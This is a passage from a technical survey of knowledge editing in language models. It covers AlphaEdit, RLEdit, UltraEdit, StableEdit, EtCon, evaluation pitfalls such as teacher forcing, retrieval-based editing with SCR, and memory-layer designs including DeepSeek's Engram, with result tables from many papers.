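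$$\lVert (W + \Delta P)K_1 - V_1 \rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta P K_p \rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta P \rVert^2$$

$K_1$ and $V_1$ contain the keys and target values of the new facts, and $K_p$ contains the keys of earlier edits. The first term stores the new facts, the second protects earlier edits, and the third keeps the update small. With $R = V_1 - WK_1$ for the changes wanted, the solution is

$$\Delta P = RK_1^\top P\,(K_pK_p^\top P + K_1K_1^\top P + I)^{-1}$$

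If $PK_0$ is exactly zero, the layer's output for the sampled facts stays the same however large the update is. $P$ doesn't depend on the new facts, so a developer needs to compute it only once per layer.

The earlier example with two-number keys shows how this works. Changing the output for the key $(1, 0)$ by $r$ also added $0.6r$ to the output for the unrelated key $(0.6, 0.8)$. To protect the unrelated key completely, the update can use only the direction perpendicular to it, $(0.8, -0.6)$. The edited key's dot product with this direction is 0.8, so delivering the full change means scaling the update by 1/0.8:

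$$W' = W + \frac{1}{0.8}\, r\,(0.8,\ -0.6)$$

This leaves out the penalty on the update's size, which would make the edit fall slightly short.

| Key | Plain edit adds | Projected edit adds |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited fact | $r$ | $r$ |
| (0.8, 0.6) | $0.8r$ | $0.35r$ |
| (0.6, 0.8), the protected fact | $0.6r$ | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | $-0.75r$ |

The protected fact doesn't change, but the unprotected key $(0, 1)$ gets a large unwanted change. If $(0.8, 0.6)$ belonged to a paraphrase, it would now get less than half as much of the correction. These side effects get worse the closer the protected key is to the edited one. If the protected key were $(0.96, 0.28)$, the update would have to be scaled by 1/0.28, and $(0, 1)$ would get $-3.4r$.

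Fang and colleagues tested the method with 2,000 edits in batches of 100.

| Llama-3-8B, 2,000 CounterFact edits | Edited prompts | Paraphrases | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
| ROME | 64.4% | 61.4% | 49.4% |
| MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |

On GPT-J, MEMIT already scored 98.6% on edited prompts, so AlphaEdit's main improvement was on neighbours, from 63.6% to 75.5%. AlphaEdit also kept Llama-3-8B's scores on six general tests at their original level through 3,000 edits, whereas with the other methods those scores were approaching zero after 2,000.

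Even with AlphaEdit, however, Llama-3-8B's score on neighbouring facts fell by more than 20 points. A method can evidently preserve a model's general abilities without preserving the facts closest to an edit. ENCORE also had no noticeable loss on general tests but scored only 60.1% on neighbouring facts.

### Where the protection runs out

AlphaEdit's guarantee covers only the sampled keys, and only approximately. According to *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization*, a key in Llama-3-8B has 14,336 numbers. A sample of 100,000 facts probably uses every direction in that space at least slightly, which is why AlphaEdit needs a cutoff of 0.01 instead of zero. As a result, each edit can disturb the sampled facts a little. A fact whose key points in a direction that the sample hardly uses has almost no protection. A Wikipedia sample would presumably give little protection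 to text that is rare on Wikipedia, such as computer code.

Repeated edits can also use up the null space. Each new edit has to avoid disturbing the earlier ones, which leaves fewer free directions. In the two-number example, protecting one key leaves a single direction, and the first edit uses it. A second edit must then either fall short of its target or damage the first.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, closely matched the original paper's scores for edited prompts, paraphrases and neighbours at 2,000 edits. At 5,000 edits, all four models they tested scored about 50% on all three measures. They suggest that the null space may have been full. But at 10,000 edits, scores on edited prompts had risen to 98% for GPT-J and 69% for Llama-3-8B. More edits shouldn't free up a full null space, so the scores at 5,000 may partly reflect a fault in the evaluation,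 though Suresh and Hariharan leave the question open.

Their general tests show clearer signs of damage to Llama-3-8B. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 after 10,000 edits. After about 5,000, it also got much worse at XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses unsafe requests and answers harmless ones that merely sound unsafe. The edited models' text was incoherent even after 2,000 edits, although a bug in the code could be the cause.

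AlphaEdit failed on Phi-3 and Gemma-2 at 2,000 edits but worked well on Qwen2.5. For Gemma-2, Suresh and Hariharan suspect the cause is a normalisation step that rescales the feed-forward layer's output before the model adds it to the hidden state. AlphaEdit assumes the model adds this output unchanged.

The damage also depends on the number of separate updates. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* reports that AlphaEdit's scores on Llama-3-8B dropped to zero when 10,000 CounterFact edits were applied one at a time. The paper's method blocks changes to the directions that ordinary text uses most and penalises changes to other directions according to how much ordinary text uses them. Adding this method to AlphaEdit raised its success rate on edited prompts from zero to 78%.

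### Normalising each edit against all the earlier ones

Two methods from 2025, RLEdit and UltraEdit, keep working over much longer sequences of edits. Both start from the gradient that ordinary fine-tuning would use, as MEND does. Unlike MEND, RLEdit trains its hypernetwork on whole sequences of edits, so the hypernetwork also learns from weights that earlier edits have already changed.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *HiEdit*, explain that RLEdit treats editing as reinforcement learning, with each weight change as an action. The reward is higher if the model gives the new answer, retains recent edits and keeps its predictions on unrelated text, and lower if the weight change is large. HiEdit adds a second network that chooses which layers to change for each edit. It changed half as many layers as RLEdit and improved on RLEdit's results by an average of 8.5%.

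UltraEdit doesn't use a hypernetwork. It calculates each update with ridge regression, a least-squares fit with a penalty on size.

RLEdit and UltraEdit also share a normalisation step. For each edit, let $z$ contain the vector entering the edited matrix and the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output. The methods replace $z$ with

$$\tilde{z} = \frac{z - m}{\sigma}$$

where $m$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each number in $z$ over all the edits so far. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, call this lifelong normalisation and offer an explanation of why it works.

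The gradients for different edits all push the weights partly in the same direction. Suppose each gradient has a shared part of length 0.1 and an individual part of length 1 that points in a random direction. Over 10,000 edits, the shared parts add up to a length of 1,000, while the individual parts partly cancel and add up to only about 100, so the shared part dominates the total change. Subtracting the mean from the gradients removes the shared part, and dividing by the standard deviation controls the scale of the updates.

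Ma and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the updates stay limited in size and those for unrelated edits become nearly perpendicular on average. Smaller updates also change the gradient distribution more slowly, which keeps the running mean accurate and helps with the next update. One assumption is that this distribution changes less and less over time, which is close to what the argument is supposed to explain. They couldn't check this assumption directly, but their running estimates stabilized in experiments.

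Edits in the second half of a sequence worked better if the model had already gone through the first half than if editing started in the middle. This supports their account that earlier edits provide a better estimate of the mean and standard deviation, although one would normally expect them to interfere with later edits. On GPT-J, consecutive updates were also close to perpendicular with normalisation and far from perpendicular without it.

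Ma and colleagues then built StableEdit, which extends UltraEdit by making a few warm-up edits to get good initial estimates and by removing correlations between the numbers in the gradient. On Mistral-7B, after about 20,000 edits from the WikiBigEdit dataset, StableEdit scored 78.9% on edited prompts. The score fell to 77.0% without the warm-up, 75.1% without the removal of correlations and 39.1% without normalisation.

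The last result, which they describe as a collapse, matches the unedited model's score of 39.1%, and the other scores were nearly the same too. Without normalisation, the edits had barely any effect. This experiment therefore shows that StableEdit's edits need normalisation to work at all, but not that normalisation prevents damage.

The table gives results for Llama-3-8B. The last column is accuracy on unrelated questions.

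| | Edited prompts | Paraphrases | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| **20,000 ZsRE edits** | | | |
| No edit | 36.8% | 35.8% | 38.9% |
| MEMIT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| RLEdit | 91.1% | 89.6% | 41.4% |
| UltraEdit | 90.1% | 87.4% | 49.5% |
| StableEdit | 90.6% | 88.4% | 48.2% |
| **500,000 WikiBigEdit edits** | | | |
| No edit | 24.9% | 35.5% | 38.9% |
| UltraEdit | 69.0% | 63.6% | 52.3% |
| StableEdit | 72.4% | 66.9% | 53.8% |

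UltraEdit scored 79.6% on edited WikiBigEdit prompts after 17,000 edits, then lost about ten points over the next 483,000 without collapsing. Ma and colleagues also ran 2 million edits in sequence on another benchmark. With StableEdit, Llama-3-8B stayed close to its original scores on five general language tasks through 30,000 edits. RLEdit and UltraEdit also largely preserved those scores.

The edited models did better on unrelated questions than the unedited model. Many of their answers to those questions must therefore have changed, whereas locality usually means that such answers stay the same. Thousands of edits in question-and-answer form may have taught the model what kind of answer the test requires. If so, some of the improvement on edited prompts may have the same cause.

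### Training after the edit

*EtCon* (2025), short for "edit-then-consolidate", adds a second stage of training instead of making the edit itself more stable. It first fine-tunes the model on the new facts while limiting how far the model's output probabilities can drift. Then it uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes out its reasoning and an answer and is rewarded for using the new fact correctly.

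Many editing tests supply the correct earlier tokens of an answer and check only whether the model predicts the next one. A model can pass such a test and still revert to the old fact when it generates text freely. Consolidation addresses this problem, but it requires another training run after the edits.

### The case for a fixed size

Editing weights keeps the model the same size, which is one clear advantage over adding memories. Ma and colleagues argue that added memories take up more space with every fact and slow the model down, because it has to search a larger store or read a longer prompt.

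The difference becomes large over long sequences of edits. Hidden states in Llama-3-8B have 4,096 numbers, so each Transformer-Patcher slot would add 8,193 parameters (a key, a value and a bias). Half a million slots would add about 4.1 billion parameters, roughly half as many as the original model has.

Some added memories, such as WISE, have a fixed size, but WISE became less reliable as edits accumulated. Edited weights must have a capacity limit too. UltraEdit's results suggest this limit is much higher than the early collapses of ROME and MEMIT implied.

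## Which approach does better on the same tests?

*HoReN* reports that AlphaEdit had 97% reliability and 74% locality after 1,000 ZsRE edits to Llama-3.1-8B. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports 74% reliability and 10% locality for the same method, model, dataset and number of edits. Much of this difference comes from how researchers score the answers.

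### Scoring with the right answer supplied

Many editing papers use a shortcut called teacher forcing instead of letting the model write its own answer. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* explains that this means appending the correct answer to the question, running the model once, and checking its prediction at each position. An early mistake can't cause later ones because each prediction is based on the correct preceding text.

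One edit changes Watts Humphrey's university from Trinity College to the University of Michigan. If the new answer has three tokens, a model that would still write "Trinity College" gets the first one, "University", wrong. But given "University", it will probably predict "of", so it scores at least one third for an answer it would never write. This is probably why unedited Llama-3-8B scored 36.8% on ZsRE edits in the tests by Ma and colleagues, while unedited Llama-3.1-8B scored 2.7% when Ren and colleagues let it write freely.

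*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how much such shortcuts inflate the scores. The researchers built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three public question sets, and used six editing methods to correct three models' wrong answers. Each edit started from an unedited copy of the model. They also ran the methods on ZsRE and CounterFact, and scored all the results in two ways.

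| | Usual editing test | Realistic test |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The question alone | Task instructions, then the question |
| Earlier tokens of the answer | The correct ones | The model's own |
| End of the answer | At the length of the correct answer | Where the model stops |
| Score | Share of matching tokens | Another model judges it right or wrong |

Average reliability fell from 95.6% to 43.8% on ZsRE, from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact and from 95.6% to 38.9% on QAEdit. The drops were similar on all three, so the scoring matters more than the choice of questions.

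Yang and colleagues then changed one condition at a time on Llama-3-8B. Teacher forcing alone made a modest difference for most methods. With task instructions in the prompt, ROME's score fell from 93.0% to 85.1% when the model had to rely on its own earlier tokens, and WISE's fell from 83.8% to 59.2%. Cutting the answer off at the correct length inflated scores far more. In the next table, the model writes freely after seeing only the question, and the judge decides whether the answer is right. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning.

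| End of the answer | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the correct length | 100.0% | 95.4% | 88.6% | 99.2% | 70.0% |
| Where the model stops | 20.2% | 47.8% | 46.1% | 30.1% | 4.6% |

The edited models often gave the right answer and then kept going. One kept repeating "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", and another wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". Part of the gap therefore comes from failing to stop rather than failing to learn the fact. With most methods, instructions in the prompt helped the model stop, but GRACE's score dropped to zero, probably because the longer prompt produced a hidden state outside the stored key's radius.

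Yang and colleagues also made 1,000 QAEdit edits in sequence. In the realistic test, average reliability was 9.3%. FT-M did best at 40.5%, but its locality ranged from 0.4% to 20.4%, depending on the model. GRACE had perfect locality but gave the new answer only about 2% of the time.

### Weight edits, added parameters and retrieval

Ren and colleagues used free generation throughout. They tested seven weight edits (including ROME, MEMIT, MEND and AlphaEdit), three methods that add parameters (GRACE, WISE and AdaLoRA, a version of LoRA) and a retrieval method called selective contextual reasoning (SCR). They mainly used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and ran some checks on models with 13 and 14 billion. Another language model, Qwen2.5-72B, judged the answers, and its judgments matched human ones in 96% of 250 sampled cases.

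He, Song and Sun, who also co-wrote the 2026 comparison, introduced SCR in *Knowledge Updating?* (2025). It stores each new fact as text and changes no weights. According to *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2025), a search model finds the stored facts closest in meaning to the question, and the language model picks the most relevant one or rejects them all. If it picks one, that fact goes into the prompt. Otherwise, the model answers as usual.

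The table shows Llama-3.1-8B after all the ZsRE edits in sequence.

| | Reliability | Generality | Locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.7 | 2.4 | 14.3 | 3.7 |
| ROME | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MEMIT | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 69.5 | 55.5 | 8.4 | 8.6 |
| WISE | 2.8 | 2.5 | 10.3 | 2.4 |
| GRACE | 60.3 | 2.7 | 10.9 | 3.3 |
| SCR | 84.4 | 75.6 | 16.0 | 46.4 |

The locality scores only make sense as the share of unrelated questions answered correctly. Ren and colleagues define locality as agreement with the unedited model, but by that definition the unedited model would score 100%, and it scores 14.3%. AlphaEdit's 8.4% is therefore about two fifths lower than the unedited model's score, and doesn't mean that editing damaged 92% of the model's knowledge.

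They also directly compared each edited model's answers with the unedited model's. After sequential edits, GRACE left 100% of unrelated answers identical, WISE 67%, SCR 46% and AlphaEdit 1.3%. SCR changed more than half of the unrelated answers although it doesn't change any weights, perhaps because it put irrelevant facts into some prompts. These changes don't seem to have made the answers less accurate overall, since SCR's locality score in the table is slightly above the unedited model's.

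Neither weight edits nor added parameters did consistently better. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, AlphaEdit averaged 35.5 over the four tests on ZsRE, compared with 19.3 for GRACE. On WikiData-counterfact, a set of false facts about popular subjects, GRACE averaged 18.1 and AlphaEdit 16.4. AlphaEdit failed on Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, where GRACE averaged 14.6 and 18.4 on ZsRE. But GRACE scored by repeating new answers to the exact questions it had stored and leaving the model's other answers unchanged. AlphaEdit was therefore more useful on the 8-billion-parameter model if users might phrase a question differently. SCR had a higher average than either method in all of these comparisons.

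### Editing a model that reasons before it answers

Ren and colleagues repeated the ZsRE test on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which writes out its reasoning before answering. The first five score columns are for edits made one after another. The reliability scores are all whole numbers, which suggests the test used 100 edits.

| | Reliability | Generality | Locality | Portability | Average | Average, one edit at a time |
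|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3.0 | 3.0 | 15.5 | 4.4 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| ROME | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 24.8 |
| RECT | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 23.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 46.0 | 35.0 | 8.0 | 7.6 | 24.2 | 22.4 |
| FT-L | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| MEND | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 26.0 |
| AdaLoRA | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.4 |
| WISE | 2.0 | 2.0 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.7 |
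| GRACE | 38.0 | 3.0 | 15.5 | 4.0 | 15.1 | 13.4 |
| SCR | 90.0 | 90.0 | 15.5 | 45.3 | 60.2 | 56.6 |

A perfect method that left unrelated answers unchanged would average about 79 here, because its locality score couldn't exceed 15.5. WISE averaged less than the unedited model.

Even single edits worked poorly, apparently because the model's written reasoning led it away from the edited fact. One edit was supposed to make Dagobert the father of Eteocles, a figure from Greek myth. The edit raised the probability of the new answer's first token, and the model began with "Dagobert?", but it continued with "Wait, no" and concluded that the father was Clovis I. After another edit, which put the star Tau Herculis in a constellation called Hornax, the model treated Hornax as the star's name and answered "Hercules". After an edit to the name of Kanye West's child, it made up a film role for West and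 answered a question about that.

The edits in these examples introduce false claims, some of them absurd, such as that the mythical king Atreus was married to Darius III of Persia. A model that checks its answer could reject these claims because they are false, so it might be more likely to keep a true correction after reasoning.

Training can also cover the model's reasoning. In *EtCon*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) edited a similar model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and then used reinforcement learning on its complete written answers. With 1,000 ZsRE examples, reliability was 88.6% and generality was 53.5%.

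Ren and colleagues tested their edited DeepSeek model on five sets of mathematics problems to see whether edits damage reasoning in general. The unedited model averaged 53.5%.

| Average mathematics score | After 10 edits | After 100 edits |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 50.7% | 0.0% |
| RECT | 45.1% | 0.03% |
| AlphaEdit | 53.9% | 53.1% |
| MEND | 0.0% | 0.0% |

RECT's scores clearly collapse by 100 edits, but its early drop may be partly a copying error. Its early scores on AIME 2024 and AMC, two of the five sets, are both 33.02%, although the unedited model scored 36.35% and 68.67% on them.

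AlphaEdit's result doesn't fit the claim in the paper's summary that weight edits "consistently damage core LLM capabilities". After 100 edits, AlphaEdit's average on three broader tests also fell only from 54.2% to 52.9%. The mathematics table has no results for WISE, GRACE or SCR, so it doesn't show whether added parameters preserve reasoning better.

### A theory of why small edits do damage

Ren and colleagues propose that an edit can be small overall but large relative to the directions in which a layer's output normally varies little. To measure this, they collect a feed-forward layer's outputs for $n$ text samples and use the singular value decomposition to find perpendicular directions $u_k$. The typical size of the outputs along $u_k$ is $\sigma_k/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma_k$ is the singular value. If an edit changes the output by $\Delta h$, the part of the change along $u_k$ is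 $c_k = u_k \cdot \Delta h$. Dividing its size by the typical size gives

$$R_k = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k}$$

Across 100,000 samples, the singular values in layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B range from about 4,922 down to about 0.0000385. A change of 0.01 gives an $R_k$ of about 0.0006 in the strongest direction and 82,000 in the weakest. If every edit pushed the output the same way, $R_k$ would grow in proportion to the number of edits.

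The argument rests on three assumptions:

- The variation in the outputs is very uneven, with some directions hardly used.
- A single edit changes the outputs little enough for a linear approximation to work.
- The directions themselves stay roughly the same over a short run of edits.

The third assumption soon fails. In their measurements, the weak directions moved quickly as edits accumulated. They expect this movement to make the damage worse. They call the theory a falsifiable hypothesis and acknowledge that a large $R_k$ doesn't by itself mean the model will fail.

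Their evidence linking $R_k$ to failure consists of rank correlations between the typical size of $R_k$ and test scores at different points in an editing sequence.

| | Reliability | Generality | Locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | −0.86 | −0.86 | −0.91 | −0.86 |
| MEMIT | −0.96 | −0.42 | −0.73 | −0.81 |
| WISE | −0.77 | −0.08 | −0.49 | −0.66 |
| AlphaEdit | −0.20 | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.35 |

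All of ROME's correlations are statistically significant, as are three of MEMIT's and one of WISE's, but none of AlphaEdit's are. The reported p-values imply only nine data points per method. More importantly, $R_k$ and the damage both grow with the number of edits, so anything else that grows with it, such as the norm of the weights, could produce similar correlations.

The single-edit measurements fit the theory less well. After one edit to the DeepSeek model with AlphaEdit, MEMIT or ROME, $R_k$ was above 1 in more than 99.9% of directions, including strong ones, in most of the layers measured. The average change in the outputs was also nearly identical for the three methods in layers 10 to 30. Yet 100 edits with ROME destroyed the model's ability to do mathematics, while 100 with AlphaEdit hardly affected it. The measurement may have picked up something besides the edits, since different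 methods gave such similar results.

In REVIVE's experiments, random changes to the weakest directions of the weight matrices did almost no harm. This is another reason to doubt the theory, since a large relative change in a direction that the model hardly uses may not matter much. It doesn't refute the theory, which concerns directions in the layer's outputs rather than in the weights.

### Time per edit and per answer

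On Llama-3.1-8B, AlphaEdit took 14.07 seconds per edit, and the edited model took 0.83 seconds to answer a question. Ren and colleagues list SCR's editing time as zero, since it only stores a sentence. But SCR took 1.67 seconds per answer with 100 stored facts and 1.75 seconds with 1,000, about twice as long as the edited model. SCR's graphics memory use stayed at about 31 gigabytes.

These figures imply that AlphaEdit's 1,000 edits would take nearly four hours and then save 0.92 seconds on each answer. The time saved would match the editing time after about 15,000 questions. A busy service would reach that number quickly, if the edited model's answers were good enough to use.

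### Does the comparison favour retrieval?

Several features of the tests suit SCR. Most of the stored facts are single sentences, and most questions ask for them directly, so SCR mainly has to find the right sentence and the model has to copy the answer. The stores are also small. SCR's reliability fell from 97.0% with 10 facts to 84.8% with 1,000, and the experiments don't show how it would do with a million. In the tests on news-like events, SCR received the original description of each event, while the weight-editing methods received facts that GPT-4o had extracted from that description.

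Ren and colleagues may also have tested AlphaEdit with poor settings. They made its edits one at a time, whereas its inventors made them in batches of 100. They also tried only two strengths for one penalty, and switching from one to the other raised AlphaEdit's reliability after sequential edits from 37.2% to 66.7% on Llama-3 with ZsRE. Other researchers have found that RLEdit and UltraEdit keep working through many more edits than ROME and MEMIT, but Ren and colleagues didn't test either.

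However, unfair settings don't easily explain one of their experiments, in which they gave the edited models the same retrieved facts as SCR. If the edits had merely failed to store some facts, retrieval should have supplied the missing ones.

| Llama-3.1-8B, all ZsRE edits | Reliability | Generality | Locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCR on the original model | 84.4 | 75.6 | 16.5 | 46.4 |
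| SCR on the model edited with AlphaEdit | 81.9 | 72.2 | 13.4 | 26.8 |
| SCR on the model with WISE | 66.3 | 56.2 | 15.0 | 27.9 |
| SCR on the model edited with MEMIT | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With AlphaEdit, the model could still copy a retrieved answer but was much worse at drawing further conclusions from it. WISE leaves the original weights intact, but its portability was only about one point higher and its reliability was much lower. For the facts in these tests, supplying the text to the unchanged model worked better than either way of changing its parameters.

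A model may not follow the text it is given. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) describes LightEdit, which retrieves an edited fact and lowers the probability of the outdated answer as the model generates text.

### What other 2026 papers measure

*HoReN* reports much better results for added parameters. Its method shifts each query toward the stored keys and compares only their directions. After 1,000 ZsRE edits to Llama-3.1-8B, it had 99% reliability, 93% generality and 99% locality, and all three stayed above 89% through 50,000 edits. But *HoReN* measures locality as agreement with the unedited model rather than correctness, which probably explains much of the gap between AlphaEdit's locality of 74% in *HoReN* and 10% in Ren and colleagues' tests. The main comparison in *HoReN* also has no portability score.

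Wang and colleagues scored HiEdit on reliability, generality and locality, and also tested whether the model retains its earliest edits. *BetaEdit* also measures general knowledge with MMLU, and reports that several methods remained effective through 10,000 edits when earlier edits were protected more strongly. These tests can show that a method stays effective over many edits, but they don't measure how well a model reasons from the new facts.

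A general test like MMLU is worth including even when the editing scores look perfect. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from* (2026) tested five combinations of model and method. After 1,000 edits, three had fallen to about the level of guessing on MMLU, including AlphaEdit on a Qwen model, at 27.5%. Edit success was still 100%, and locality looked normal. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) addresses another weakness in testing by reporting scores with both teacher forcing and free generation.

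Li and colleagues provide the best evidence for weight edits under realistic scoring. They prompted models to reason step by step, let them end their answers on their own, and had GPT-4.1 judge the answers. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B after 1,000 sequential ZsRE edits.

| | Reliability | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.8% | 2.4% | 38.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 18.7% | 14.0% | 6.3% |
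| AlphaEdit, then reinforcement learning | 50.4% | 38.7% | 5.4% |
| WISE | 4.3% | 3.1% | 2.2% |
| GRACE | 5.5% | 3.9% | 37.9% |
| EtCon | 73.5% | 63.1% | 30.2% |

Reinforcement learning on the unedited model raised reliability only to 5.2%, so the edits contributed something that free generation had not brought out. However, the extra training couldn't restore a model that had already collapsed. On Qwen2.5-7B with QAEdit, AlphaEdit scored zero both before and after the training.

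EtCon's portability was 26.2% after 1,000 edits, and its reliability fell to 58.2% after 3,000. SCR's portability was 46.4% in Ren and colleagues' ZsRE tests. Li and colleagues didn't include a text-retrieval method, and the two papers used different prompts and judges, so these portability scores aren't directly comparable.

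## Can facts be written into memory tables a model was built with?

In an ordinary transformer, an edit has to change weights that the model also uses for unrelated text. Some newer models also have large tables of vectors, learned in pretraining along with their other weights, and look up only a few entries at a time. Changing an entry is a weight edit because the entry is already part of the model. But like a change to an added memory slot, it directly affects only the inputs for which the model looks up that entry.

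### Memory layers

A memory layer replaces an ordinary feed-forward layer with a much larger set of memory slots. In the design tested by Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024), in *Memory Layers at Scale*, the layer computes a query vector $q$ from the hidden state, finds the $k$ keys that match it best, and returns a weighted sum of their values:

$$I = \text{TopK}(Kq), \qquad s = \text{softmax}(K_I\,q), \qquad y = s\,V_I$$

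$I$ is the list of chosen slots, and $K_I$ and $V_I$ contain their keys and values. A lookup might read 32 slots out of a million.

Comparing the query with a million keys for every token would be slow. *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019) solved this by building each key from two halves. Combining 1,024 first halves with 1,024 second halves gives 1,048,576 keys. A key's score is the sum of its halves' scores, so each of the 32 best keys must combine one of the 32 best first halves with one of the 32 best second halves. The model therefore scores 2,048 halves and 1,024 combinations instead of a million full keys.

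The tables mainly helped with factual questions. Berges and colleagues gave a model with 1.3 billion ordinary parameters a memory table with 128 billion more. On factual questions, it came close to Llama 7B, which took ten times as much computation to train. Replacing more than about three of the model's ordinary feed-forward layers with table lookups made it worse.

### Training only the slots that a fact uses

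A model with a memory layer can still forget. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, found that training every slot the new text reads damages other abilities, probably because some of those slots do general work such as handling syntax. Their method trains only the slots that the new text reads unusually often. It scores each slot with TF-IDF, a formula from document search:

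$$\text{score}(i) = \frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)} \cdot \log\frac{N+1}{n_i+1}$$

Here $c(i)$ is the number of times the model reads slot $i$ in the current training batch, $N$ is the number of batches in a background sample of general text, and $n_i$ is the number of those batches in which the model reads the slot.

Suppose a batch makes 10,000 reads and the background sample has 1,000 batches. One slot gets 50 of the reads, but 990 of the background batches also read it. Another slot gets 10 reads, but only 4 background batches read it. The second slot scores about 100 times higher. Training then adjusts the values of the top-scoring slots and leaves everything else fixed, including the keys.

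Lin and colleagues taught 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, to a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a million memory slots in one layer. Each batch contained paraphrases of a single fact, and training changed 500 slots at a time. They tested the model afterward on Natural Questions, a separate set of factual questions. Its score fell by 11%, compared with 71% after LoRA and 89% after full fine-tuning, and it learned the new facts at least as well as it did with those methods.

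When Lin and colleagues tried many learning rates, LoRA ranks and numbers of slots, their method still had the best trade-off between learning and forgetting. They trained LoRA and the fully fine-tuned model without a memory layer, so the architectures differed. But a memory layer alone can't explain the result, because fully fine-tuning the model with a memory layer caused even more forgetting.

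They also counted the slots that the model read both for every paraphrase of a fact and for the question about it, and typically found 100 to 500, so these models don't store one fact per slot either. Updating fewer slots was often enough, though. For the name of the cat in the television series *Rising Damp*, the paraphrases and the question shared 169 slots, but the model answered correctly after 25 slots were updated.

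### Adding memory layers to an existing model

In *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) added memory layers to Qwen-2.5-0.5B, which had been pretrained without them. They first trained the new layers on 50,000 chat responses, then used sparse updates to teach the model to answer medical exam questions. They chose which slots to update using a score based on KL divergence, which compared how often the model read each slot when processing the batch and when processing background text.

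| | Medical questions | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Trivia questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.4% | 13.1 | 25.6% |
| Memory beside the feed-forward layers | 36.9% | 12.7 | 25.2% |
| Memory in place of those layers | 35.4% | 16.6 | 17.9% |
| LoRA | 39.0% | 15.5 | 19.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8% | 18.9 | 16.3% |

Sparse updates caused little forgetting when the model kept its original feed-forward layers, but they taught it about half as much as LoRA did. The experiment tried only one learning rate per method, so LoRA with a lower rate might have struck the same balance between learning and forgetting. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) reports a better result for sparse updates on factual questions, with the model learning quickly and forgetting little. Full fine-tuning taught it less and badly damaged its mathematical reasoning.

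### DeepSeek's Engram module

A memory layer uses the hidden state to choose which slots to read. The Chinese company DeepSeek developed Engram, a module that chooses entries from the text alone (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026, *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*). The module is not a product of the company Engram, which published the method for choosing a LoRA rank.

At each position, the module takes two short token sequences, called n-grams: the last two tokens and the last three. "Princess of Wales" would be an n-gram if each word were a token. A fixed formula, called a hash, converts each n-gram into row numbers in several tables. The module joins the vectors from those rows into one vector $e$. Two n-grams may share a row in one table but are unlikely to share rows in all of them.

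The same n-gram always retrieves the same vector, whatever the context. A gate therefore compares the vector with the current hidden state $h$:

$$\alpha = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{norm}(h)\cdot \text{norm}(W_K e)}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

$W_K$ is a learned matrix, "norm" rescales a vector to a standard size, $d$ is the number of entries in the hidden state, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The module multiplies $W_V e$ by $\alpha$, where $W_V$ is another learned matrix. It then mixes in information from nearby positions and adds the result to the hidden state. If the vector doesn't suit the context, the gate can reduce its effect to almost nothing.

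Cheng and colleagues compared two mixture-of-experts models with 26.7 billion parameters each. In such models, each feed-forward layer is split into many smaller networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. One model had 72 experts per layer, and the other had 55, with a 5.7-billion-parameter memory in place of the rest. The memory raised the score on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, from 48.8% to 50.7%. It raised the score on BBH, a set of hard reasoning problems, by more, from 50.9% to 55.9%.

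The hidden states at layer 5 of the model with the memory most resembled those at about layer 12 of the model without it. This suggests that looking up common names and phrases saves the early layers from working them out.

When Cheng and colleagues switched off the memory in the trained model, it kept only 29–44% of its performance on tests of factual knowledge but 81–93% on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the prompt. They conclude that the memory is the main store of factual knowledge. This may go too far, since the rest of the model had learned to rely on the memory's output. If the memory mainly identifies names, removing it would also stop later layers from retrieving facts stored elsewhere. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that never training the model without its memory could distort the results.

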